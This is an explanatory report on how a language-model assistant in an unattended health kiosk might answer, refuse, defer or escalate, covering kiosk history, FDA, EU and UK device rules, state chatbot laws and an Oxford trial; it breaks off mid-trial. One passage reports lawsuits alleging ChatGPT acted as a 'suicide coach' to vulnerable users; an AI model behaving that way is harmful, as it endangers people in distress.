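# How a language model assistant in an unattended health kiosk should behave

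## What an unattended health kiosk is and what its assistant can do

A health kiosk is a computer installed in a public place where people can find health information, measure something such as their blood pressure, check in for an appointment or speak to a clinician elsewhere. Most are touchscreens on a stand, while others are booths with a seat, a door and medical instruments. An unattended kiosk has no staff member present or watching, and anyone can use it without giving a name.

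An operator can now connect such a screen to a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, which composes a reply to whatever a person types or says. Sunshine Coast Council in Australia has trialled this outside health care. According to iTnews' *Sunshine Coast Council trains AI kiosk for in-person help*, residents at the council's municipal centre could ask questions of "Laura", an avatar that runs on an OpenAI service. Answering health questions this way is riskier. Because nobody will be there to step in, the operator has to decide in advance which ones the assistant should answer and when it should send the visitor to a person.

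### What people have used health kiosks for

*The Role of Health Kiosks in 2009* (Jones, 2009) sorts kiosks by how people come to use them. An opportunistic kiosk stands in a supermarket or a library and serves whoever stops. An integrated kiosk is a step in a clinical process, such as the check-in screen at a clinic. Jones found seven uses across both kinds: taking medical histories, health promotion, self-assessment, patient feedback, registration, access to one's own records, and remote consultation.

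The largest opportunistic scheme Jones studied belonged to the National Health Service (NHS) in England, which had 136 kiosks in pharmacies, libraries, shops and walk-in centres by October 2001. The kiosks showed much the same information as the NHS website, and some had a handset that connected the user to an operator at NHS Direct, then the telephone helpline. The NHS withdrew the kiosks around 2005.

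*The Role of Health Kiosks* (Maramba, Jones and colleagues, 2022) updates earlier evidence with 134 primary studies published between 2009 and 2020. The main purpose was health information in 35% of them, clinical measurement in 21%, screening for a particular condition in 13%, remote consultation in 8% and patient registration in 6%. Only three studies concerned triage (sorting people by how urgently they need care), and all three took place in hospitals or specialist clinics. About 70% of the studies described integrated kiosks, 24% described opportunistic ones, and the rest covered both. Only eight were set in pharmacies. Most of the research is therefore about kiosks used within a clinical process, usually with staff nearby, and much less is about kiosks that a passer-by comes across alone.

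Kiosks are still useful even though most people carry a phone. Maramba and colleagues point out that phone ownership falls with age (in 2019 only 40% of British adults over 65 had a smartphone) and that a kiosk can offer vetted information immediately, without a download. They also cite a New York study of remote consultations in which kiosk users were more likely than app users to be visiting from elsewhere. Some people at a kiosk will therefore have no other device, and some will not know where the nearest hospital is.

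### Automation in today's kiosks, and who is nearby

Health services are automating kiosks, though mostly with older technology than language models. On 24 June 2026 the Queen Elizabeth University Hospital in Glasgow began checking in emergency patients at touchscreens, as Digital Health reported in *NHS Greater Glasgow and Clyde rolls out digital triage system* (2026). Three other hospitals in the area were due to follow within about two weeks. Patients answer a few questions about their symptoms, and the clinical team uses the answers to help decide whom to see first. Neighbouring Lanarkshire has the same product, eTriage, which is a structured questionnaire rather than an open conversation. Its questions follow the Manchester Triage System, an established scheme for ranking emergency patients by urgency, and take about six minutes, according to HTN's *NHS Lanarkshire set to launch digital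 check-in and triage system in A&E*.

The Glasgow kiosks are also far from unattended. According to *Accident & Emergency*, NHS Greater Glasgow and Clyde's page for patients, staff continuously monitor the answers and remain responsible for all decisions about care. Anyone who cannot use the screen, or would rather not, can check in at reception. The questions are only in English, and people who need another language go to a member of staff.

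In the southern Philippines, 384 public school teachers tried an "AI-enabled" kiosk during workplace wellness sessions between July and October 2025. The kiosk measured blood pressure, collected answers about risk factors and applied fixed rules to produce colour-coded results. It prompted users to see a professional when a value fell outside the recommended range. Jalani (2026), in *Implementation, Acceptability, and Actions After Using an AI Workplace Health Kiosk*, reports that physicians and trained staff were present throughout to explain that the results were not diagnoses. The team also took one of the two machines out of service for recalibration after it produced an odd result.

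A South Korean machine comes closer to the unattended case. It stands in front of a pharmacy and sells over-the-counter medicines when the pharmacy is shut, but only after the customer has spoken to a pharmacist by video, as Asia Business Daily reported when the government first allowed a trial. According to Bizhankook's *Recommendations to Expand Remote Medication Dispensers*, the pharmacist must advise the customer on the medicine and record the whole transaction, and there were only eight of the machines nationwide. The Korean Pharmaceutical Association opposes even this arrangement, partly because it doubts that a pharmacist can properly establish by video what the customer needs the medicine for. American consultation booths also depend on a remote human. In Slawsky (2026), *The OnMed CareStation targets healthcare access gaps as telehealth accelerates*, the chief executive of OnMed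 describes booths in libraries and community centres where licensed clinicians consult and prescribe over a link.

Forward, an American start-up, tried to remove the human from the kiosk and raised $100 million in 2023 for its CarePod. *Former Googler Adrian Aoun raises $100 million for walk-in AI healthcare pods* (Oreskovic, 2023) describes the CarePod as an eight-foot cube that the patient enters alone. Business Insider reported that patients drew their own blood and ran their own tests without speaking to anyone. Forward closed in November 2024. According to JUCM, an urgent care journal, it had planned to deploy 3,200 pods a year but had installed five, and it had logistical problems and technical trouble with the automated tests. Five pods in about a year provide very little evidence about whether the idea was safe.

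All of these systems except the CarePod involve a person, either in the room or remotely. A language model that answers health questions without one does more on its own than any of them, so most of the evidence on how it should behave has to come from other settings.

### How a language model assistant is put together

The word "assistant" covers several pieces of software, and the language model is only one of them.

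The model is a program trained on a very large body of text. It receives text and continues it, a fragment of a word at a time. Training gives it a good deal of general medical information, but nothing about this kiosk, this neighbourhood or what this operator considers safe to put on a public screen. The operator supplies some of that in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the visitor's words. A system prompt might require short replies in plain language and forbid any medicine dose that does not appear in an approved source. Models usually follow these instructions, but not always.

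The operator further narrows the assistant's answers with a library of pages that a clinician has checked. When someone asks a question, search software finds the closest passages and adds them to the model's input, with an instruction to answer from them. A general practice in Wales has a roughly similar assistant, which takes opening hours and procedures from the practice's website and explains medical terms from NHS reference pages, according to IT Brief UK's *Clarence Medical Centre launches multilingual AI assistant* (2026).

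An input filter checks the visitor's words before the model receives them, for instance for signs of an emergency, and an output filter checks the model's draft reply before it reaches the screen. Some filters are word lists and others are smaller models. Both kinds let some harmful material through and block some harmless material.

Connected functions let the assistant do more than produce text. For example, it can open a map or place a call. The model writes a request in a fixed format, and ordinary software carries it out. A kiosk can also have a physical call button with its own line, which still works if the model fails.

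Suppose a visitor asks aloud whether a hay fever tablet will make her drowsy. Speech recognition turns her question into text, and the input filter flags nothing. The search software retrieves the approved page on antihistamines, the family of medicines that includes these tablets. The model receives the system prompt, that page and the question, and drafts a three-sentence answer. The output filter passes the answer, and the screen shows it. If she then asks about driving, the software sends the model the earlier exchange with the new question, because the model itself keeps nothing between turns. The software stores the exchange for one session, meaning one visitor's use of the kiosk from the first touch or word until the screen is cleared.

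A mistake can enter at any of these steps. *CliniKiosk* (Adhikari), a proposal from an American school, combines GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer ones have surpassed, with speech recognition and a search of PubMed, the database of medical research. On 500 simulated cases, the system's measured rate of invented content was zero, but its treatment recommendations were accurate only 56.8% of the time. Keeping a model from making things up evidently doesn't ensure that it gives the right advice. The design also includes email verification and a memory that personalises later conversations, so it is meant for users who log in and come back, unlike those at a kiosk in a doorway.

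### What the setting takes away

An unattended kiosk combines four conditions. A health app on someone's own phone or a staffed desk has only some of them.

The assistant does not know who the visitor is, so it has no medical record listing allergies, current medicines or past illnesses to check an answer against. It doesn't know the visitor's age or whether they are pregnant unless they mention it, and it cannot verify what they say. The visitor may also be asking on behalf of someone at home. But anonymity can be useful. Maramba and colleagues cite emergency department studies in which patients preferred HIV screening at a kiosk to screening by a person, possibly because they felt safer disclosing intimate details to a screen. An operator who required a login to retrieve medical records might lose visitors who came because the kiosk was anonymous.

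No one supervises an unattended health kiosk. A receptionist can see that a man is grey and sweating while he insists he is fine, or hear that a woman's speech has begun to slur, but a text assistant has only the visitor's words. The lack of supervision also means that if the kiosk starts giving strange answers at midnight, it may continue until someone complains or an alarm reaches the operator.

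Visitors share the kiosk, so it doesn't start with their language, text size and earlier questions in place, as their own phone would. It is also less private than a phone, because the person waiting behind can see the screen and the next visitor may find the last conversation still open. An open session is also a clinical hazard. If the next visitor begins typing before it clears, the model receives both people's words as a single history and may answer the second person's question using the first person's age and allergies.

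The visit is usually short. A pharmacist who realises an hour later that she misread a label can often telephone the customer. The kiosk's operator has no phone number for the visitor, so can't correct a mistake or ask whether the fever came down after the visitor leaves. Jalani reports what 189 teachers did after using a kiosk with staff on hand. Even there, about one in six had done nothing further a week or two later, mainly because they were unsure what to do next or saw no urgency. The assistant therefore has to make anything the visitor needs to remember clear before they leave.

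### Four ways to respond

Given those limits, the assistant can respond to a request in four ways. It can answer by giving the information the visitor asked for. It can refuse a request for something it should not provide to anyone at the kiosk. It can defer by giving the safe part of an answer and saying which professional should settle the rest, and how soon. It can escalate by interrupting the conversation and directing or connecting the visitor to urgent human help.

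The hay fever tablet can illustrate when the assistant should answer, defer, refuse or escalate. If a visitor asks whether the tablet causes drowsiness, the assistant should answer. If she adds that she takes several heart medicines, it can still describe the common side effects, but it should defer on the combination and tell her to check with a pharmacist before taking the first tablet. It should refuse a request for help forging a prescription. If she types that she took the tablet ten minutes ago and her throat is swelling, the assistant should escalate, regardless of what they were discussing before.

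People often confuse refusing with deferring. The assistant refuses because of what the visitor wants, so more facts about the visitor do not change the refusal. It defers when it lacks facts or an examination that a professional can supply. If it flatly refuses when it should have deferred, the visitor leaves without the safe part of the answer and without knowing whom to ask.

The assistant also needs somewhere to send people when it defers or escalates. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that an AI health coach at Tāmaki Health, a New Zealand primary care provider, directs patients back to established clinical pathways when it detects physical symptoms or mental distress. Those patients already have a clinic, but a kiosk user may not, so the operator has to arrange where the assistant will send people before the kiosk is switched on.

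### A kiosk in a pharmacy entrance

An unattended health kiosk might stand in the entrance of a town pharmacy. The shop closes in the evening, but the outer door stays unlocked and the screen lit all night. The kiosk has a keyboard, a microphone, a library of approved health pages and a call button. The nearest member of staff is at home asleep. Four people use the kiosk in one night.

A man types that his chest has felt tight since dinner and asks what he can take for indigestion. A mother in a hurry asks how much paracetamol to give her child for a fever, but doesn't mention the child's age or weight, or whether the child has already had some. A teenager checks that the entrance is empty, then asks about emergency contraception. Another visitor says he is a nurse on his way to a shift and asks for opioid doses.

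## Where regulators separate health information from clinical advice

A pharmacy can hand out printed leaflets about indigestion without a regulator's permission, because a leaflet is not a medical device. If a kiosk in the pharmacy tells a man what is probably causing the tightness in his chest, its developer may need that permission. Most visitors' requests fall somewhere between these two cases. Regulators in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom draw the line between health information and clinical advice differently, and most of their rules are older than chatbots.

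Device law determines which functions need review before a company may market them. An answer can be lawful without review and still be dangerous to a visitor if the assistant has no information about their age and medicines.

### When software becomes a medical device in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a product is a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing a disease or other condition, or for curing, mitigating, treating or preventing disease. Software alone can meet this definition.

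Because the test depends on the maker's intention, the same language model can fall on either side of it. A company that offers a general-purpose chatbot and makes no medical claims can argue that it never meant the chatbot to diagnose anyone. That argument is much weaker for a kiosk operator who gives the same model a system prompt about symptoms, attaches a library of clinical pages and puts up a sign inviting people to ask about their health. An on-screen notice reading "not medical advice" may not help much, since the FDA can infer intention from a product's design and distribution. *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), by the health law firm Hall Render, advises companies to consider realistic outputs and user interactions as well as their own product claims.

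The FDA considers each function of a product separately. In a kiosk, giving the pharmacy's opening hours is outside the FDA's concern, the blood pressure cuff is itself a device, and a conversation about symptoms is hard to classify. Hall Render points out that using AI does not by itself turn a function into a device.

In 2016, through the 21st Century Cures Act, Congress removed several kinds of software from the definition of a medical device: administrative software, software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to treating disease, electronic patient records, and software that only moves, stores or displays certain data. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* also describes a conditional exclusion for clinical decision support, which is software that helps someone make a medical decision. According to the report, developers can find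 it difficult to tell whether a function is a device.

The FDA's *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* gives examples of software that the agency does not consider a medical device, including searchable medical reference works, patient education and tools for finding the nearest medical facility. Patient education software can filter its content by the patient's characteristics without becoming a device. The kiosk could therefore show the mother who wants to know about paracetamol the dosing table from the package. If the assistant instead works out a dose for her child and tells her to give it, the function looks much more like treatment.

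### Why the decision support exemption stops at professionals

Congress limited the decision support exclusion to software that recommends to health care professionals how to prevent, diagnose or treat a disease, so it doesn't cover a kiosk that advises the public directly. The software must also let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software. Programs that analyse medical images or signals don't qualify.

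The exemption makes sense only when a trained person can check the software's suggestions, and an unattended kiosk has no such person. If a program suggests that a customer's two medicines interact, a pharmacist can look up the evidence, notice that it concerns a much higher dose, and ignore the suggestion. A kiosk visitor could read the same evidence without realizing that the dose matters.

The visitor who says he is a nurse does not change this, because the test is based on the maker's intended users, and a kiosk in an open doorway is intended for the public. A terminal behind the counter that requires a staff login would be a different product and might qualify.

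Until the FDA revised its decision support guidance in January 2026, it held that software giving one specific recommendation, rather than a set of options, fell outside the exemption. The agency now does not intend to regulate such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other criteria, according to *2026 Clinical Decision Support and General Wellness Guidance Updates*, a summary by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics. One of those criteria is that the user is a health professional, so the change does not apply to a kiosk for the public.

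The FDA's general wellness guidance, revised the same month, is a little more useful to a kiosk operator. It covers low-risk products that promote healthy living. The new version is more permissive toward non-invasive products that estimate measurements such as blood pressure, provided the maker offers them for wellness and doesn't claim that they diagnose or treat anything. Under certain conditions, such a product may tell a user that a reading outside the usual range could be worth showing to a professional, but it must not name a disease or suggest a treatment. An operator can rely on this policy for an assistant that encourages visitors to walk more, but not for one that interprets their symptoms.

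Neither document addresses consumer chatbots that answer health questions, although many people were already using them. An operator therefore has to reason from policies the FDA wrote for other software.

### Low-risk functions that the FDA leaves alone

Some software meets the definition of a device but poses so little risk that the FDA exercises enforcement discretion, which means it chooses not to apply the device rules even though it legally could. The FDA publishes 19 examples. Several are close to what a kiosk would do:

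- A program takes a checklist of common signs and symptoms and returns a list of possible conditions, with advice on when to see a professional.
- A questionnaire about symptoms ends in a recommendation for the type of health care facility that best suits the user.
- A user enters a herb and a drug, and learns whether the literature reports an interaction between them.
- A patient or caregiver receives a report on drug interactions and side effects, based on the patient's age, sex, diagnosis and current medicines.
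- An app lets a user start a nurse call or emergency call that someone has set up in advance.

This list is fairly generous. The drug interaction example allows a good deal of personal detail, and the facilities example permits a recommendation, not just information. But none of the 19 examples covers calculating a dose for a particular child or advising someone to stop a prescribed medicine.

It is unresolved whether a language model that does one of these things in open conversation gets the same treatment as a checklist. There is a decent argument that it should, because the FDA regulates functions by purpose and risk, and a recommendation to visit an urgent care clinic is the same whether it comes from a form or a chat. The list is also expressly incomplete, which leaves room for software that didn't exist when the FDA wrote it.

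The argument against treating a chatbot like a checklist is that the checklist's low risk depends on its form. Its questions and results are fixed, so a clinician can inspect every path through it before anyone uses it. A visitor can tell a chatbot anything, and two people who describe the same symptoms may get different replies. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) advises companies that have relied on enforcement discretion for generative AI tools to reconsider, particularly if the tools give health information to patients. That advice seems right for a kiosk. The FDA can also withdraw its discretion, since the list covers only what it does not intend to enforce "at this time".

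An operator can reduce the uncertainty by using a fixed questionnaire whose rules choose the type of facility. The language model would only interpret the visitor's replies and explain the result in plain words. UpDoc, a product that the FDA cleared in December 2025, offers some precedent. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes it as a conversational interface to a deterministic protocol, supervised by a clinician. MedTech Dive, a trade publication, has reported that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. The two accounts conflict unless one counts UpDoc's fixed protocol as the regulated part. UpDoc's clearance is still a poor precedent for an assistant that takes open questions from strangers with no clinician involved.

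### How strongly an output directs action, and how bad a wrong one would be

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. It is not guidance, even in draft. The agency states that the paper changes no policy, sets no expectations for companies, and does not address whether the FDA would need new legal powers to act on the ideas. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that existing decision support policy has not changed. The paper gives operators nothing to comply with, but it is the best available account of how the FDA thinks about a chatbot's answers.

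The paper proposes judging each function on two scales. The first measures what the function does and how independently it does it. Crowell & Moring list four positions on this scale:

1. Non-directive information leaves the choice of action to the user. The paper's example is a score for the risk of a future cardiovascular event.
2. Action-directing information steers the user towards a particular step, such as a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care.
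3. Supervised action means that the software does something itself, such as prescribing a medicine, while a professional oversees it.
4. Autonomous action means that it does so alone.

The second scale measures the harm that could follow if someone relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Risk rises along both scales, and the FDA would expect more evidence as risk increases. A function can be quite independent and still fairly safe. For example, autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks as less risky than autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

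A kiosk assistant that only talks would occupy the first two positions, where placement on the grid depends mostly on the consequences. According to Innolitics, the FDA places advice to use hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy low on the grid. It places advice on whether to go to an emergency department with chest pain, or on adjusting a dose of long-acting insulin, high on the grid, although all three are only text on a screen. The question from the man with the tight chest therefore falls near the top of the range for informational software, and the hay fever question from the previous section would fall near the bottom.

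The boundary between informing and directing is gradual. According to Hall Render, an output becomes more directive as it becomes more specific, personal or focused on action, even if it avoids words such as "should" and "recommend". For example, a visitor might feel faint after starting a blood pressure tablet. Telling them "Some blood pressure tablets can cause dizziness" gives general information. "Your dizziness probably comes from the new tablet" applies that information to one person. Nearly everyone would take "People in your position usually skip the next dose" as an instruction, even though it isn't phrased as one.

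The FDA notes that adding a disclaimer such as "talk to your doctor" may not make an action-directing output any less directive. This matters for kiosks because companies worried about liability usually add that phrase. If the assistant tells a visitor to halve her dose and then to consult her doctor, it has still given her a dosing instruction, and she has no doctor to consult at midnight. To defer properly to a doctor, the assistant would have to leave out the dose.

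Patients may also be unable to recognise a wrong answer. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA considers patient-facing functions potentially riskier for this reason. Arnold & Porter note that the agency links this to the decision support exemption, which also depends on whether the user can check the software's reasoning. A kiosk is an extreme case, since the visitor may have no one to ask and no record of the answer after leaving.

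The FDA would judge a conversation as it is likely to unfold, rather than one reply at a time. A visitor might ask what causes heartburn, then say that hers is worse on stairs, then ask whether she can wait until Monday. Each reply might seem a reasonable continuation of the last, but by the third the assistant is deciding whether a possible heart problem can wait two days. An operator who classifies the kiosk by the opening question will therefore misclassify it.

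The paper covers both advice that isn't urgent enough, which can delay needed care, and advice that is too urgent, which can cause anxiety, use up emergency staff's time and eventually lead people to ignore the kiosk. An assistant that sent everybody to hospital would therefore not count as cautious. The FDA is also considering ranking measurements higher on the scale of consequences, since a user can rarely tell whether a blood pressure reading is correct.

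"Call an ambulance now" is highly directive, and the consequences of getting it wrong are severe, but it may also be what the man with the tight chest most needs to read. A high place on the FDA's grid would mean that the maker should produce more evidence that the function works, not that it should leave the function out. An operator who kept the assistant vague to avoid regulation, and withheld emergency advice so that it looked less like a medical device, would be risking the visitor's safety for a legal position that might not hold anyway.

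### Support for the framework and objections to it

The FDA took comments until 19 October 2026 and received more than 500, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, the professional society for regulatory specialists. They came from patients, health care providers and device companies (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). Part of the debate was over who should be accountable when a device fails, and provider groups wanted it to be the developer (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*).

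Grading software by risk has wide support. The AMA, the largest association of American doctors, has called for risk-based oversight of generative AI. In its comment, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which represents businesses including device makers and AI companies, calls the two scales "a meaningful conceptual advance." It also agrees that adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction does not make it any less directive.

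The Chamber's main complaint is that the FDA has not explained how to place a product on either scale. Two companies could describe nearly identical assistants differently, and two reviewers could disagree about both. The Chamber asks for objective criteria with worked examples, and it worries that sharp lines between categories would lead companies to design products to fit a category rather than to address the risks. This criticism is fair. In the dizziness example, reasonable people could disagree about whether "your dizziness probably comes from the new tablet" is already directive.

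The Chamber also objects to treating software as riskier merely because patients use it. It contrasts a tool that gathers information for a future appointment with one that recommends changing a medicine at once, and argues that the FDA should consider every step between the output and the clinical decision, including any review by a qualified person. This argument is persuasive in general but does little to support an unattended kiosk, where visitors often read the output and act on it without anyone else reviewing it.

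*FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), by the law firm Covington, points out that the FDA's paper also does not explain which generative AI functions are devices, or how the grid relates to the three existing device classes. The first omission is more serious for a kiosk operator, since a scale of device risk is little use to someone who doesn't know whether they have a device. Covington also doubts that an answer will come soon. The FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but the key guidance came years later.

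Lenz (2026), a device regulation specialist, is less convinced in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the framework is new. She compares it with the international risk management standard ISO 14971, under which manufacturers already weigh the probability of harm against its severity. She thinks the FDA should have begun by explaining how a company should specify what a generative AI device must do, because nobody can set a pass mark without that specification. Likewise, nobody can properly classify or test a kiosk assistant until its operator has written down which questions it should answer.

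### Europe and the United Kingdom

The European Union has no counterpart to the FDA's list of functions it does not regulate. Its Medical Device Regulation covers software that a maker intends for purposes such as diagnosing, monitoring, predicting or treating disease. Official guidance excludes software that only stores or transmits data or performs a simple search, so the Regulation may not cover a searchable library of health pages, though it probably does cover a model that interprets a visitor's own symptoms.

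Once software is a device, rule 11 of the Regulation sets its class. Software that supplies information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is in class IIa by default. It is in class IIb if a decision could lead to a serious deterioration in someone's health or to surgery, and in class III if it could lead to death or irreversible harm. For all three classes, the maker needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses devices. The rule applies equally to decisions by doctors and patients.

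Read literally, rule 11 would put an assistant that assesses chest pain in class III, the same class as heart valves. The official guidance permits a lower class when the software only informs or steers a decision. Even so, a symptom function that might qualify for enforcement discretion in the United States would probably need outside certification in Europe. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed revising the Regulation, including rule 11, so these classes may change.

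The EU's AI Act adds separate duties. Since 2 August 2026, chatbot providers have had to make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Heavier duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI medical devices that a notified body must assess. For those devices, the Act as adopted in 2024 set a starting date of 2 August 2027, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that EU legislators agreed in 2026, postponed it to 2 August 2028.

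The Act's list of high-risk uses also includes emergency triage of patients, and the Omnibus moves the date the requirements for this use apply from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It is unclear whether a kiosk that tells people to go to hospital performs emergency triage. If it does, the provider must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs. An operator would struggle to provide that oversight at an unattended kiosk and might need remote staff.

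In the United Kingdom, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) also looks first at the maker's purpose. In its 2023 article *Large Language Models and software as a medical device*, the agency explained that a general-purpose model is unlikely to be a medical device if its developer makes no medical claims, but a model that a company develops or adapts for a medical purpose is likely to be one. An operator who turns a general-purpose model into a health kiosk assistant has adapted it in the way the MHRA describes.

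The MHRA's software guidance similarly distinguishes giving reference information from applying automated reasoning to a person's details, for example to calculate a dose. Under Great Britain's current rules, much of this software falls into class I, the lowest class, which manufacturers can certify themselves. The MHRA intends to move some of it into higher classes, and in September 2025 it set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in health care. The NHS in England also requires suppliers and health organisations to follow two clinical safety standards for health software, DCB0129 and DCB0160, whether or not the software is a device. A kiosk in an NHS building would therefore need a documented hazard assessment.

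### State laws on chatbots that act as clinicians

American states license doctors, nurses and therapists, and several now regulate software in that role too. Their laws apply even when the FDA does not regulate a product. The laws differ considerably, so an operator with kiosks in several states will probably find it simplest to meet the strictest version everywhere.

California has the most direct rule against impersonation. Since January 2026, its Assembly Bill 489 has barred companies from using terms or phrases in an AI system's advertising or functionality that imply a licensed professional is giving the advice. Calling the kiosk's avatar "Nurse Anna" would be an obvious mistake. A reply beginning "as your pharmacist" could also be a violation, and the model might produce one even if nobody planned it. The operator therefore needs to check the assistant's replies as well as the kiosk's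 signage.

Other laws require disclosure of AI use. California's Assembly Bill 3030 requires clinics, doctors' offices and other health facilities that use generative AI to communicate with patients about their clinical information to say so and explain how to reach a human. In a continuing chat, the notice must stay visible throughout. The law exempts messages that a licensed provider has read and reviewed, but an unattended kiosk could not use that exemption. The law names health facilities rather than pharmacies or libraries, so whether it applies may depend on where the kiosk is. Utah requires people in licensed occupations to disclose their use of generative AI in high-risk interactions, including those that involve health advice. Texas requires health care providers to tell patients when they use AI in their care.

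The strictest rules apply to therapy. In August 2025, Illinois banned offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. Nevada bars companies from offering AI systems programmed to provide mental health care and from claiming that their systems can provide it. Utah permits mental health chatbots but regulates their disclosures and use of personal data.

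Under these laws, the assistant can still say a good deal to someone in distress. The Illinois law, for example, exempts self-help and educational material that does not claim to be therapy. A kiosk can explain what a panic attack is, name local services and connect a visitor to a crisis line. In these states, it should avoid holding a counselling session in which it explores the visitor's feelings over many turns and proposes a treatment.

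State attorneys general can also act under general consumer protection law. In August 2025, the attorney general of Texas, Ken Paxton, said that he was investigating companies that promote chatbots for mental health, as Law360 reported in its account of an FDA advisory meeting that November. The same account describes a wave of lawsuits against OpenAI alleging that it released an addictive version of ChatGPT, which at times became a "suicide coach" to vulnerable users. OpenAI says that it trains ChatGPT to calm conversations that could become dangerous and to direct people to help outside the chat.

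The Texas investigation is relevant to kiosk operators because it concerns how companies market their chatbots. A banner promising "safe, trusted health answers" could attract similar attention. The model's developer may also set its own limits, so an operator could break its contract with a reply that no statute forbids. Law360 also reported that OpenAI's usage policy, for example, prohibited using its products for medical advice or other advice that requires a professional licence.

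### Placing a kiosk's sentences on the line

The table below applies these distinctions to eleven sentences an assistant might display. The third column gives each sentence's probable status under current US medical device law, and the last gives suggestions based on safety, regardless of the law. In the European Union, the sentences from the symptom list down would probably make the assistant a device in class IIa or higher.

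The placements at the top and bottom are fairly secure. Those in the middle are uncertain because the FDA's examples describe a checklist or questionnaire, while the kiosk has a conversation. The instruction to call an ambulance is uncertain because the sources conflict. The existing examples include recommending a type of facility and starting an emergency call, which suggests leniency, but the discussion paper puts emergency advice about chest pain among the riskiest informational outputs.

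| Sentence on the screen | Directiveness, and harm if wrong | Probable US device position | How certain | What safety suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Blood pressure is the force of blood against your artery walls." | Non-directive; limited | General education, not a device | High | Answer |
| "The nearest emergency department is on Mill Road." | Non-directive; serious if the address is out of date | Directory information, not a device | High | Answer, and keep the directory current |
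| "Regular walking helps many people keep a healthy blood pressure." | Mildly directive; limited | General wellness | High | Answer |
| "This hay fever tablet makes some people drowsy." | Non-directive; limited to moderate | Reference information, not a device | Fairly high | Answer from the approved page |
| "Studies report that St John's wort can make the contraceptive pill less effective." | Non-directive; moderate | Enforcement discretion | Fairly high for a fixed look-up, lower if the model composes the answer | Answer, and defer to a pharmacist on what to do |
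| "Symptoms like yours can come from indigestion or from a heart problem." | Partly directive; severe | Enforcement discretion for a checklist | Uncertain for a conversation | Check for an emergency before listing causes |
| "A walk-in clinic is the right place for this." | Directive; severe if the case is an emergency | Enforcement discretion for a questionnaire | Uncertain for a conversation | Say it only after ruling out red flags, the signs of a possible emergency |
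| "This could be your heart. Call an ambulance now." | Strongly directive; severe | A device function, possibly under enforcement discretion | Uncertain | Say it whenever the symptoms call for it |
| "Your reading means you have hypertension." | A diagnosis; moderate to severe | A device function | Fairly high | Show the reading, and defer on the diagnosis |
| "Give your child 5 ml now." | Strongly directive; severe | A device function, with no matching example on the FDA's list | Fairly high | Defer unless the assistant has the facts that the approved dosing table requires |
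| "Stop taking this tablet." | Strongly directive; severe for some medicines | A device function, with no matching example on the FDA's list | Fairly high, less so for a suspected allergic reaction | Defer to a professional, but escalate at once if the visitor's throat is swelling |

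## What the assistant must ask a visitor it knows nothing about

Three of the four people who use the pharmacy kiosk overnight leave out a detail that affects the right answer. The man with the tight chest doesn't mention whether he is sweating or short of breath, the mother doesn't give her child's age, and the teenager doesn't say how long ago the sex was. A pharmacist would ask for these details, but chatbots often don't. A randomised trial led from the University of Oxford gives the best evidence of what can go wrong when people have to decide for themselves what to tell a chatbot.

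### The Oxford trial

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine they were at home with a set of symptoms and to decide what to do. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios. The underlying conditions were bleeding around the brain, a blood clot in the lung, pneumonia, gallstones, kidney stone pain, ulcerative colitis (an inflammatory bowel disease), anaemia, tinnitus, hay fever and the common cold. Each scenario also included irrelevant details, so participants had to work out what mattered.

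The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o, one to Meta's Llama 3 and one to Cohere's Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's. Each group produced 600 responses.

The researchers measured two outcomes. Participants chose a level of care on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance, and the researchers compared each choice with the one the three doctors had agreed on. Participants also listed the conditions they had considered. The researchers marked a list as correct if it included at least one condition that four other doctors had thought relevant.

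Given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition and chose the right level of care about as often. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

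The models themselves chose the right level of care in 56.3% of cases even when they had every fact, so asking better questions can solve only part of the problem.

Information was lost in both directions between users and models. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, which suggests that users had not told them enough. Users then left many of the correct suggestions out of their final answers. In the 30 transcripts that Bean and colleagues read closely, 16 users began with only part of the necessary information, and only seven of them mentioned further symptoms later. One person given the gallstones scenario never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

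Small omissions could change the advice completely. Two people told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o advised that person to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

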